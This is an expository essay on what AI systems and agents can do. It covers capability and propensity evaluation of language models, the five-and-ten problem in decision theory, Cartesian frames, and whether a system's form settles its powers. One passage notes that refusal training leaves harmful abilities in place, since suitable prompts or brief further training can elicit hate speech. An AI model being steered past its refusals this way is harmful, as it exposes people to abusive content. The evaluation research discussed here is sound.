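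An agent that succeeds only by luck is not reliable. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random. It could produce any text, including a correct proof, but almost no claim about what it is able to do would be true. They set no fixed success rate, because the threshold depends on the capability. Harmful behavior may be a concern even if the model produces it in only one set of circumstances.

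They turn the definition into a procedure for evaluators:

1. Decide what counts as doing X, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts, and run the queries under each.
3. Apply a test of trying, chosen in advance, to every output, and discard the outputs that fail it.
4. Conclude that the model is able to do X if it reliably succeeds on the remaining queries in at least one set of conditions.

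An evaluator testing a general claim about the model may vary every background condition. An evaluator testing a claim about a product holds fixed whatever the product's users can't change, which on a chat website usually leaves only the prompt to vary. Harding and Sharadin also recommend using different prompts for different models when comparing them, because a prompt that suits one model may handicap another.

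Step 3 matters because an evaluator who dismissed every wrong answer as a failure to try would find a model able to do any task on which it gave a few right answers. Fixing in advance what counts as trying prevents this, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution when few outputs count as attempts. But the test of behaviour can't always distinguish a failed attempt from a successful attempt at something else. Suppose a model asked for a sum always gives an answer that is one too high. Its answers change with the numbers but not with the wording, and it might be adding badly or correctly computing *x* + *y* + 1. For some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input may matter, so there is nothing irrelevant to vary. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone doesn't determine what an output is directed at, and that evaluators may have to examine the model's internal workings.

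### A model that goes from 12% to 70%

A language model might solve 120 of 1,000 mathematics problems when someone simply asks it to, then solve 700 after brief further training on other problems. Could it already solve such problems before the further training?

The score of 12% doesn't settle this, because it doesn't show in how many of the 880 failures the model tried to do the task. The table describes two models that would get the same scores.

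| | Attempts before training | Solved | Attempts after training | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reticent model | 150 | 120 (80% of attempts) | 875 | 700 (80% of attempts) |
| Weak model | 1,000 | 120 (12% of attempts) | 1,000 | 700 (70% of attempts) |

The reticent model usually did something else, such as following the problem with another of the same kind. On Harding and Sharadin's account, if 80% is reliable enough and the 150 problems it attempted weren't just the easy ones, it could already solve these problems and training only made it try more often. The weak model tried every time and usually failed. It could still have had the ability before training if some other prompt, perhaps one with worked examples, would have raised its score to 70%. If no prompt or other background condition would have done so, it gained the ability in training.

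An average can also hide differences between problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability separately for each problem, as the probability that a model solves it. It treats the model as incapable of solving a problem if that probability is below about 2.3%, and sets a higher threshold for reliable capability to exclude lucky guesses. Suppose the weak model has a 12% chance of solving each problem on each independent attempt. Its chance of solving a given problem at least once in 20 attempts is then 1 − 0.88²⁰, or about 92%. If instead it always solves the same 120 problems and never solves the rest, extra attempts would not increase the number it solves.

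Harding and Sharadin would say that the 70% score belongs to a different model, because training changes the parameters. They see only a difference of degree between adjusting an old model and training a new one that starts from the old one's parameters. But they accept that if very little training is enough, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. They suggest that the amount of computation required could measure how hard the ability is to bring out. This seems right for the reticent model. The weak model, however, lacks the ability until training adds it, much as a cutter adds a dead lock's missing notch, so needing little training doesn't show that the ability was already there.

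Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, would attribute the capability to a larger system. They define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context. They give the example of a battery, a wire and a socket, which, when properly connected, are disposed to light a bulb that someone screws in. No single part or pair of parts has this disposition. By the same reasoning, the disposition to reach 70% belongs to the original model together with the training examples and the training procedure, since removing any of them would prevent the result.

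The two accounts can agree about what any system would do. Harding and Sharadin credit the model with what it does in its best background conditions, while Barack and Jaegle credit the model and those conditions together. But the choice between them affects what should be tested. A company that offers the original model on a website needs to know what it does with users' prompts, and one that publishes the parameters also needs to know what other people could train it to do. If the same brief training produced nothing when it started from random parameters, the original model must have contributed something, even if only the power to acquire the ability quickly.

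### "Cannot" and "does not"

The reticent model could have solved most of the problems but didn't, while the weak one was unable to, if no other conditions would have helped. Harding and Sharadin apply the same distinction to models that developers have trained to refuse harmful requests. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between outputs guide further training. It makes a model much less likely to produce hate speech, but suitable prompts can still elicit it, and a little more training undoes the effect. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the model usually keeps the ability and tries less often. If a perfect filter is added to the output, the product as a whole can't produce hate speech, although the model inside it still can.

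A harder case, which parallels Lehrer's red candy example, is a model trained so effectively not to attempt a task that no prompt could make it try. Perhaps it would succeed if it tried, but it seems wrong to say that it can. Harding and Sharadin doubt whether the conditional is definitely true or false here, because their notion of trying is so thin. If necessary, they would adopt the amendment about practically available actions. They suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out.

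This explains "available" without relying on ability, but it makes ability depend partly on propensity, since a model that is unlikely enough to do something counts as unable to do it. Ability and propensity remain distinct only because propensity varies with the conditions. A model that refuses a request 999,999 times in a million with its usual prompt, but complies half the time with another, is able to comply. A model is unable to do something only if, in all the conditions that count, it would practically never try or would fail if it did.

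It is much easier to show by trials that a language model can do something than that it cannot, because an evaluator would have to show that no prompt gets the model to do it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts.

### Measuring propensities

A model may be able to do something but rarely do it, so Harding and Sharadin recommend reporting how often it tries. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues set out to measure propensities on a scale, as psychologists measure abilities. They count any systematic tendency in a model's behaviour, such as a bias or an appetite for risk, as a propensity.

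They start from a standard model of capability in psychological testing. The probability that a system with capability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty *b* is

P = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

The number *a* sets how sharply success rises with capability. When θ equals *b*, the probability is one half, and more capability always helps.

With propensities, too much can be as bad as too little. Suppose a system has to choose the pot with more money in it, and it has some preference for red or blue. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference would. Each task therefore has an ideal band of propensities, from a lower limit *l* to an upper limit *u*, and the probability of success is

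P = σ(*a*′(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*′(*u* − θ)) / σ(*a*′*r*)².

Here θ is the system's propensity and *r* is half the width of the band. Dividing by σ(*a*′*r*)² makes success certain in the middle of the band, however narrow it is. The adjusted slope *a*′ = *a* + e^(1/*r*) − 1 is steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the probability close to one half at the limits. If *u* goes to infinity, more of the propensity never lowers the probability of success, and the formula becomes the one for capability. The table compares a capability task of difficulty 0 with a propensity task whose band runs from −2 to 2, taking *a* = 1 for both.

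| θ | Success on the capability task | Success on the propensity task |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 4% |
| −2 | 12% | 54% |
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 88% | 54% |
| 4 | 98% | 4% |

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four propensities in twelve language models, including GPT-4o, o1 and versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. None of the twelve was near the frontier by 2026. The propensities were a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions on things one doesn't know about. For each propensity, they wrote roughly 250 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that wrong answers would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of capability. GPT-4.1 estimated the ideal band for every question. Each model then answered the questions with no special instructions and with seven prompts that ranged from strongly encouraging one extreme to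 strongly encouraging the other.

In most cases, the measured propensity followed the prompts closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9. Exceptions included correlations of 0.12 for the Nemo model and 0.60 for GPT-4o on introversion. Without any prompting, Llama 3.2 was strongly inclined to take risks, scoring −2.79 on a scale whose labelled levels run from −3 to +3. It also stayed on the cautious side of ultracrepidarianism when prompts pushed it the other way. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues couldn't tell whether it was incapable of following those prompts or resisted them, so the problem of distinguishing "cannot" from "does not" also arises when measuring propensity.

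They then tested whether propensities help to predict which questions a model will get right. The test used 360 questions, each with a passage, and half had no answer in the passage. One version of a statistical predictor received ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 capabilities. Other versions also received ratings for ultracrepidarianism or for all four propensities. The score is the probability that the predictor ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so guessing scores 0.5.

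| Prompted ultracrepidarianism | Capabilities only | With ultracrepidarianism | With all four propensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.686 | 0.703 | 0.689 |
| 0 | 0.673 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| +2 | 0.670 | 0.689 | 0.689 |

The average gains were therefore at most 0.02, but individual results varied more. Gemma 3 improved from 0.815 to 0.864 when the prompt encouraged overconfident answers, while one version of Qwen 3 fell from 0.629 to 0.586 when the prompt encouraged caution and the predictor used all four propensities.

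Romero-Alvarado and colleagues repeated the comparison on six existing tests not designed with propensities in mind, including the SAT and the LSAT. When the predictor had trained on other questions from the same tests, adding propensities gained only 0.0015, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38). On tests it had never encountered, where prediction is hardest, the gain was still small but larger, at 0.019 (p = 0.0068), with an improvement for ten of the twelve models. In all these comparisons, the predictor used ratings of what the questions demand, not the propensities the researchers had measured in the models. The gains are therefore evidence that those ratings carry information, but they support the formula for propensity only indirectly.

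## What a deterministic agent could do

A language model that refuses a request with one prompt may comply with another, so evaluators can learn what it could do by changing the conditions. This method can't show what else an agent could do under fixed conditions. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so its code and input together determine a single action. Suppose such a program controls a robot that faces a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The program is designed to get as much money as possible, and it will take the $10. Anyone who works through the program with this input can derive only that action. Yet to choose the better bill, the program has to compare taking the $10 with taking the $5, even though it will never take the $5.

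Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, trace the difficulty to the agent being part of the world it acts on. They contrast Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, a robot inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures, and ask what different presses would produce. Emmy's action is itself a fact about her world, so she has no function into which she could feed different actions, and it is unclear what it means for her to choose the best one.

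### "Could" as a label in a search

*Possibility and Could-ness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains "could" by describing a simple planning program. The program starts with the current state, a goal and a set of actions, each of which turns one state into another. It collects the states it has found a way to reach, and it has a plan once the goal is among them. For example, if it can get from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, it adds Berkeley to the collection. The program has to treat its own actions as reachable from the start, or it would have nothing to search through.

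On this account, an agent could reach a state if it has found a chain of actions that would lead there, even if it is certain that the agent won't take those actions. Yudkowsky holds that a man who isn't suicidal could jump off a cliff, although it is physically impossible that he will, because his brain will never choose to. The man still has to compare his options, since that is how he arrives at the only action he will ever choose.

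This partly answers the puzzle about form. A planning program produces one action when run, but its text also contains a list of the actions it compares. Another program might consist of the single line "take the $10". Robots running these two programs would behave identically in front of the two bills, but only the planning robot would have an alternative in Yudkowsky's sense.

The objection is that these labels describe the agent's model of the world and may be wrong about its powers. If the robot's arm is too short to reach the $5 bill and its model leaves out the arm's length, the search will label "holding the $5" as reachable. A chess program that looks three moves ahead won't label a forced win in ten moves as reachable, even if it would find the win by playing on. Yudkowsky accepts that could-ness is "in your map, not directly in the territory". That suits his purpose of explaining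 why people feel free in a deterministic world, but an engineer who wants to know what the robot can do needs to know how long its arm is.

Yudkowsky also recommends the fuller wording "I could reach state X by taking action Y, if I wanted". This is a claim about the world, and it can be false even if the agent's model implies it. But it is a version of the conditional analysis of ability, so it faces Lehrer's objection about the red candy, which applies equally to the man on the cliff.

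For a deterministic program, it is also hard to say what the "if" clause describes. On the standard account of counterfactuals, we look at the closest possible worlds in which the program outputs "take the $5". But what a given program outputs for a given input is a mathematical fact, so there are no such worlds. There are worlds in which the robot runs a different program or has a hardware fault, but they may be a poor guide to what the working robot would get.

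Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. Functional decision theory recommends choosing as if one were setting the output of one's own decision procedure, and it relies on such conditionals. Kocurek writes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that the theory's proponents admit they have no full account of these conditionals.

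### The five-and-ten problem

One might hope to avoid counterpossibles by using the plain "if" of elementary logic. The five-and-ten problem shows how this can go wrong, even when an agent knows everything about its situation and has only to pick the larger sum. Demski and Garrabrant present it with two short programs. The world program, U, runs the agent program, A, and pays whatever amount A outputs. A has the full text of both programs, including its own, and works as follows:

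- It spends a set amount of time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if A outputs 5, U pays *x*, and if A outputs 10, U pays *y*", where *x* and *y* are each 0, 5 or 10.
- If it finds a proof of such a statement with *x* greater than *y*, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10.

If A searches for proofs for long enough, it always takes the $5. This is surprising because U pays $10 if A takes the $10 and $5 if A takes the $5, so we would expect A to find no proof that taking the $5 is better.

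The explanation is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that if a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. In symbols, with □ for "has a proof", □(□P → P) → □P. Let P be the statement "if A outputs 5, U pays 5, and if A outputs 10, U pays 0". The argument then runs like this:

1. Suppose P has a proof, and A searches for long enough to find it.
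2. Because 5 is more than 0, A outputs 5.
3. U then pays 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. A doesn't output 10. Elementary logic counts "if A outputs 10, U pays 0" as true whenever A doesn't output 10, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. This reasoning uses only the text of the two programs, so the formal system can reproduce it.
6. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
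7. A finds the proof and takes the $5.

The proof is correct, and P is true, but only because A takes the $5, which makes the statement about the $10 vacuously true. Thinking for longer doesn't help A, because the argument depends on A having enough time to find the proof.

A person who knows that she will take the $10 may also have absurd ideas about the alternative, such as "I'd have to be blind to take the $5". Demski and Garrabrant point out that this does her no harm, since she still takes the better bill. The formal agent's absurd belief is about the $10, so it takes the $5 and never finds out that the belief is false.

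Spurious proofs can also mislead agents less contrived than A, which outputs 5 if it finds the right kind of proof and 10 by default. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks for any proof of what both actions pay, starting with the shortest. It takes the $10 here, because a very short proof shows that each bill pays its face value. But Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, explains why relying on the shortest proof isn't safe in general. If the world program has to do a long calculation before it pays the larger amount, the non-spurious proof gets longer, while the spurious proof stays about the same length because it can ignore that part of the program. If the long calculation led to a payment of nothing, the agent might even make the right choice because of a spurious proof.

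### Proposed repairs

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs has a similar problem. It might evaluate an action by the payoff it expects if it takes that action, which involves dividing by the probability of taking it. If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, the calculation gives 0/0. If no agent can be quite certain, because a cosmic ray might disturb its circuits, the calculation avoids 0/0, but *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that it may then give the wrong answer.

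Suppose the robot reaches for the $10 only after a cosmic ray has hit it, and a robot that has been hit drops the bill nine times in ten. The expected payoff given that it reaches for the $10 is $1, so it keeps taking the $5. That figure is correct for damaged robots, but this robot is undamaged.

The robot could instead learn from experience, but if it never takes the $10, it never sees the result. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* identifies this as an obstacle for agents that learn to assign probabilities to logical statements. One solution is to try each action occasionally at random. Demski and Garrabrant note that the agent must not be able to predict when it will do this, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

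Random trials can still mislead. In their example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can tell what sort of person he is. A single random theft might go well for him because the interviewer can't foresee it, but if he were disposed to steal, the interviewer would see that and not hire him.

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) presents a repair, worked out with Vladimir Nesov, that keeps the proofs. Before comparing its actions, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take one of them. If it can, it takes that action at once. This rule is known as "playing chicken with the universe". As long as the agent's formal system proves only true statements, the agent never finds such a proof, because acting on it would make the proved statement false.

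The rule also blocks the spurious proof about the $10. The text of the world program is enough to prove that taking the $10 pays $10. If there were also a proof that taking it pays nothing, the two together would prove that the agent doesn't take it, and the rule would then make the agent take it. The agent's action is still fixed in advance, but its own formal system can't prove that it will reject any of the alternatives. For this check, Slepnev's agent needs an oracle that can determine whether any given statement has a proof, which no ordinary program can do.

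*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) found that agents of a related kind have no other safe strategy. These agents also have an oracle, and for each action they go through the possible payoffs in a known order and record the first one they can prove. Suppose an agent tries $5 first for the $5 bill and $0 first for the $10 bill. If it could prove that it won't take the $10, it would record $0 for that bill and take the $5. By Löb's theorem, it does record $0 and take the $5.

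If the agent instead tries the highest payoff first for every action, a proof that it won't take the $10 would make it record $10 for that bill and take it, so no such proof can exist. Benson-Tilsen proved that this order, which has the same effect as playing chicken, is the only one that guarantees the best available payoff whatever the payoffs are. But the agent seems to be deliberately limiting its own self-knowledge, and an agent that could rewrite itself might delete the rule. The rule also has no straightforward version for probabilities.

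A less ambitious agent can avoid the problem by not comparing its actions. Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, considers an agent that takes an action once it has proved that the action reaches a fixed goal, such as getting at least $7. The only conditional it relies on is about the action it takes, so that conditional can't be vacuous. The problem returns if the agent has a fallback, such as taking the $10 unless it can prove that another action pays more. It may then prove that taking the $10 pays $1, and so take the $5, which makes the statement about the $10 vacuously true.

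The most direct fix is to edit the world program. A comment on *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* suggests replacing the agent's program with one that just outputs a given action, calculating the payoff, and repeating this for each action. This gives the correct payoffs, $5 and $10, but, as the same discussion acknowledges, it assumes that the agent can be cleanly separated from everything else.

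In a more realistic case, the world might contain a copy of the agent, or a machine that predicts the agent's actions and has a disguised version of its program inside. Someone would have to decide which of these to replace. A comment on Slepnev's 2011 post remarks that anyone who can find every instance of the agent in the world has already solved the problem. Demski and Garrabrant likewise write that dividing the world into an agent and a remainder with a hole for the agent is "most of the work".

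### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames start from such a division. As Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define it, a Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds has three components:

- A, the set of options open to the agent.
- E, the set of options for the environment, meaning the states it might be in.
- A function that takes each pair of an option *a* and an environment *e* to a world, *a·e*, in W.

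A frame can be written as a table, with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each environment and a world in each cell. This makes the five-and-ten problem trivial. The agent's options are 5 and 10, there is one environment, and the cells contain "gets $5" and "gets $10". Each cell is part of the definition whether or not the agent chooses that row, so the table doesn't rely on a conditional that could be vacuous.

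A property of the world, such as "someone gets wet", corresponds to the set S of worlds in which it holds. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, uses this to define what an agent can do:

- The agent can **ensure** S if there is an *a* in A such that *a·e* is in S for every *e* in E. At least one row then lies entirely inside S.
- The agent can **prevent** S if there is an *a* in A such that *a·e* is outside S for every *e* in E. At least one row then lies entirely outside S.
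- The agent can **control** S if it can both ensure S and prevent S.

In a frame for Kenny's pack of cards, every row contains both red and black cards, so Kenny can't ensure either colour. Ensuring an outcome is a much stricter standard than being able to achieve it. Usain Bolt was able to run his record time, but he couldn't ensure it, because that would have required him to succeed in every environment in the frame.

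### An umbrella in rain and sun

In Garrabrant's main example, the agent either carries an umbrella or doesn't, and the weather is either rain or sun. There are four worlds: *ur* (umbrella, rain), *us* (umbrella, sun), *nr* (no umbrella, rain) and *ns* (no umbrella, sun).

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | *ur* | *us* |
| No umbrella | *nr* | *ns* |

The agent can ensure {*ur*, *us*}, the set of worlds in which it has an umbrella, by choosing the top row. It can prevent the same set by choosing the bottom row, so it controls whether it has an umbrella. It can't ensure {*ur*, *ns*}, the worlds in which it has an umbrella exactly when it needs one, because neither row lies inside that set.

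Adding the option "umbrella only if it rains", whose row is *ur*, *ns*, makes {*ur*, *ns*} ensurable. No other set becomes ensurable, because the larger sets containing {*ur*, *ns*}, such as {*ur*, *us*, *ns*}, already were. The agent still can't control {*ur*, *ns*}, because no row avoids both of its worlds. To control it, the agent would also need the option "umbrella only if it's sunny", whose row is *nr*, *us*. Garrabrant adds both conditional options to represent an agent that sees the weather before it decides.

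| Property | Two original options | With "only if it rains" | With both conditional options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an umbrella {*ur*, *us*} | Control | Control | Control |
| Has an umbrella exactly when it rains {*ur*, *ns*} | Neither | Ensure | Control |
| Isn't caught in rain without one {*ur*, *us*, *ns*} | Ensure | Ensure | Ensure |
| It rains {*ur*, *nr*} | Neither | Neither | Neither |

Observation also depends on the agent's options. Garrabrant says an agent can observe whether S holds if, for every two options, it has an option that matches the first when S holds and the second when S doesn't. An agent with all four options can observe whether it is raining, but an agent with only three can't, because none of its options combines "no umbrella if it rains" with "umbrella if it doesn't". This is a little odd, since its behaviour can already depend on the rain.

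Under this definition, no agent can both observe and control the same thing, provided E isn't empty. An agent that did both could adopt the policy "make S false if S is true, and true if S is false", which contradicts itself.

What the agent can do also depends on which environments the frame includes. Garrabrant adds a third column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, so all four rows end in the same world, *m*. The agent then controls nothing. It can no longer ensure that it has an umbrella, because it may never exist. It can still ensure that it has one if there is no meteor. The agent itself has not changed, so a list of what it controls depends on both the agent and the circumstances the frame includes.

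### Where the options come from

Taking options as given makes it possible to compare agents precisely. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a driver who can take a seaside road or a highway and then discovers a third road through the countryside. A mapping from her old frame to the new one matches each old option with one that has the same results, so she can do at least as much as before. Similarly, they model a commitment by treating the agent that has bound itself as a subagent of its earlier self, with fewer options. They also apply the approach to a corporation, its departments and its staff, which can all be agents in different frames over the same worlds.

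However, these powers follow from other powers that the frame assumes, not from a description of the agent's form. Garrabrant and colleagues follow the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, who defined an act as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases", so every member of A is already a power. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* explicitly takes the agent's free choice among its options as the most basic building block.

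Suppose a deterministic program makes a robot carry an umbrella exactly when it rains. If A includes only what the program does, the frame has a single row, *ur*, *ns*. The robot can ensure that it has an umbrella exactly when it rains, but it controls nothing, because controlling a set requires one row inside the set and another outside it. If we add the other three rows, the same robot controls whether it has an umbrella. Both frames satisfy the definition, and the theory doesn't determine which one is right for this program.

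The theory also doesn't determine which side is the agent, because swapping the rows and columns of any frame gives another frame. In the swapped umbrella frame, the weather has the options "rain" and "sun" and controls whether it rains. Few people would conclude that the weather makes choices, but their reason can't come from the table.

Different ways of looking for options in a program give different answers. For the robot with the two bills, one could list the actions its program compares. If the program is the single line "take the $10", that list is empty. One could instead list every movement the arm can make, which might include tearing up both bills, even if no line of the program mentions it. Or one could list what the robot would do with each other program that fits in its memory. An owner worried about software tampering needs this last list, but an owner who only wants to know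 which bill the robot will take can run its current program.

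## Whether form settles powers

A Cartesian frame starts with a given list of an agent's options, and the text of a program can support several different lists. To infer a system's powers from its form, we need a description detailed enough to determine what the system would do. We can find out how much detail is enough by starting with only the pattern of relations among the system's parts and adding to it until the description determines the system's powers.

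### Bare structure

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can infer the structure of the unperceived physical world but nothing else about it. For example, we can infer that the stimuli behind musical notes form a series corresponding to pitch, but not what those stimuli are like in themselves. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman compared this knowledge to what a blind man could be told about a picture. He found Russell's view attractive, but objected that it leaves us knowing almost nothing about the unperceived world.

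Two systems of related things have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that two members of one system are related exactly when their partners are. Newman's example is a society of four people in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, while the other two pairs are strangers. Four dots on a circle, with lines joining neighbours, have the same structure, even though being joined by a line is a different relation from knowing someone.

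Any four things also form a ring under some relation. For a spoon, a stone, a padlock and the Moon, it is the relation that holds between the spoon and the stone, the stone and the padlock, the padlock and the Moon, and the Moon and the spoon, but between no other pairs. Nobody has any use for this relation, but it meets Russell's own definition, on which a relation is just the class of all the pairs that satisfy some condition, since the condition can be a list of pairs.

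A list can produce any other pattern as well. Four things make six pairs, and a relation like acquaintance either holds or doesn't hold for each pair, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns. Any four things exhibit all 64, each under a different relation. The statement "some relation arranges these things in a ring" is therefore true of every set of four things, and we learn from it only how many things there are.

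We learn much more if the statement names the relation. Suppose all 64 patterns of acquaintance among four people are equally likely. If we learn that *acquaintance* arranges them in a ring, only three patterns remain, one for each person who might be the stranger to A, which gives us log₂(64/3), or about 4.4 bits, of information. If we learn only that some relation arranges them in a ring, all 64 patterns remain possible.

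Russell's defenders might say that only real relations count, and that a relation defined only by a list of pairs is fictitious. Newman answered with an example of four events. Suppose science has discovered one real structure among them, and a map of that structure lets us name them *a*, α, β and γ. We could list pairs that relate *a* to each of the others but not the others to one another. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" connects the same pairs, and it is more than a list. The defenders then have to say that this relation is real but unimportant. Newman replied that we can't compare the importance of relations if we know only which pairs they connect.

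He concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, and suggested "causal proximity", which holds roughly between events that are next to each other in space and time. This saves a version of Russell's theory, but once we admit one piece of knowledge that isn't about structure, it is hard to say why there couldn't be others. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* suggests that the structuralist could instead take relations "in intension", distinguishing them by what they consist in as well as by which pairs they connect. That excludes relations made by just listing pairs, but it also seems to add something besides structure to the description. Russell's reaction is uncertain. Landini, in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the published text of the letter Russell sent Newman in April 1928.

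The same point applies to diagrams. Suppose an engineer draws a combination lock with a dot for each part and a line between any two parts that touch. Someone who doesn't know what the lines stand for could take the drawing to describe the same number of pebbles. Even someone who knows that the lines stand for contact couldn't use the drawing to tell the working lock from the dead one, because the third cam touches the bar whether or not it has a notch. A description of form has to include the right relations and say what they are.

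### A record of physical states

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that we cannot tell what a system is computing even from a complete, moment-by-moment physical record of it. Such a record seems to contain everything that bare structure leaves out. His argument concerns finite automata, abstract machines with a limited number of states and a rule that gives the next state. A physical system implements an automaton if its physical states correspond to the automaton's states in a way that makes the physical changes follow the rule.

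Putnam claimed that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton without inputs or outputs. An open system is one that nothing shields from outside influences, such as a rock. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, sets out the argument for an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, while the rock passes through four regions of its possible states. With one minute for each region, it runs like this:

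1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because gravity and radiation from its surroundings keep changing it in ways that don't repeat.
2. Call the set of exact states that the rock passes through in the first minute *r*₁, and those of the next three minutes *r*₂, *r*₃ and *r*₄. These sets don't overlap.
3. Define a physical state *a* as being in *r*₁ or *r*₃, and a physical state *b* as being in *r*₂ or *r*₄.
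4. Map *a* to A and *b* to B. As the rock goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, the automaton goes through A, B, A, B.

| Minute | Exact states of the rock | Grouped state | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *r*₁ | *a* | A |
| 2 | *r*₂ | *b* | B |
| 3 | *r*₃ | *a* | A |
| 4 | *r*₄ | *b* | B |

The same rock implements an automaton that goes through A, B, C, C if we just group its states differently. Like Newman, Putnam takes things that nobody would normally put together and joins them with an "or".

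Many cognitive scientists and philosophers have held that anything that implements the right automaton has a mind. If Putnam is right, they have to accept that rocks have minds. John Searle argued similarly that so many changes go on among the more than 10²⁵ atoms in a brick wall that some pattern of changes must match the working of a word processor. Sprevak points out that one could ask Searle to show that such a pattern exists, whereas Putnam constructs one in his argument.

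The obvious objection to Putnam's argument is that "in *r*₁ or *r*₃" isn't a natural state. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, rejected the argument for another reason. He didn't rely on this objection because he thought that whether something has a mind should be an objective matter, and he doubted that any objective line between natural and unnatural states could settle it.

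### Transitions that did not occur

The rule "A is followed by B" can mean that B came next each time the system was in A. Chalmers requires what he calls a strong conditional, under which B would come next however the system came to be in A. The rock fails this test in two ways.

One failure is that the changes that did take place, such as the one from *a* to *b*, depended on the particular influences that reached the rock during those four minutes. If a truck had driven past in the second minute, the rock might have ended up in a state outside all four regions. Putnam argued that the rock's state, together with its surroundings, fixed what came next, but his proof also uses the conditions at later times. Chalmers replied that this is hardly more interesting than saying the next state is fixed if we fix the next state.

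Putnam's mapping also fails to account for changes that never took place. Suppose the automaton's rules also say that C leads to D and D leads to C. The rock was never in a state that Putnam mapped to C during its four minutes, so nothing about it corresponds to these rules. In Chalmers's terms, the rock matches only a trace of the automaton, the sequence of states in a single run. A videotape of someone's life would go through a matching sequence too, but it wouldn't think, because it could not have gone differently.

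If Chalmers is right, saying that a system implements an automaton includes claims about what the system would do in states it never enters, so the description already ascribes dispositions. Someone who knows that a computer is running a certain chess program can often infer how it would answer a given opening, but they are inferring one power from another. The program's text alone lists the transitions a machine would have to make to run it, and it doesn't follow that a particular computer would make them.

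Chalmers then showed that strong conditionals are easier to satisfy than they look. Suppose a system contains a clock that reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial that stays wherever someone leaves it. We can write each state as a pair giving the clock's reading and the dial's position:

| Dial position | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | A | B |
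| 2 | C | D | C | D |

With the dial at 1, the system goes through A, B, A, B. With the dial at 2, it would have gone through C, D, C, D. Every rule now holds, including those this run never tests. With more dial positions, the same system can implement any automaton that has no inputs, as long as the clock doesn't run out. Chalmers took this to show that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, since each of their states can lead to only one other.

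Inputs allow an automaton to branch, which a clock that ticks on regardless of its inputs can't imitate. But a system could contain a memory that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, as a tape recorder does. Chalmers proved that any system with such a memory and a dial implements every automaton that would give the same outputs for the same inputs. For example, a device that outputs 0 whatever number it receives, if fitted with a recorder and a dial, implements an automaton that works out whether each number is prime and outputs 0 either way. Chalmers found this counterintuitive but saw no way to avoid it for automata of this kind. Requiring a system to implement the right automaton would then add almost nothing to requiring it to behave in the right way, so a giant table of responses might meet both requirements.

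### Parts that vary independently

Chalmers's solution used automata whose states have parts, which he called combinatorial state automata. For example, an ordinary automaton for a mechanical counter with three wheels has 1,000 states, from 000 to 999, with no internal structure. The combinatorial version has three components with ten values each, and each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The rules cover every combination of values, so the tens wheel must advance on the next press if the units wheel reads 9, and otherwise stay still.

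Suppose someone tries to imitate the counter with three recorders, one for each wheel, each registering only button presses. The tens recorder has recorded four presses. If the units digit had been 9, the tens digit should have advanced on the fifth press, and if the units digit had been 5, it should not have. But the tens recorder would go into the same state in both cases, so the imitation fails.

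To get round this, every component would have to record the states of all the components at every step. A system with three components would then triple in size at each step. After 100 steps, it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers concluded that no physically realistic system could implement an automaton this way.

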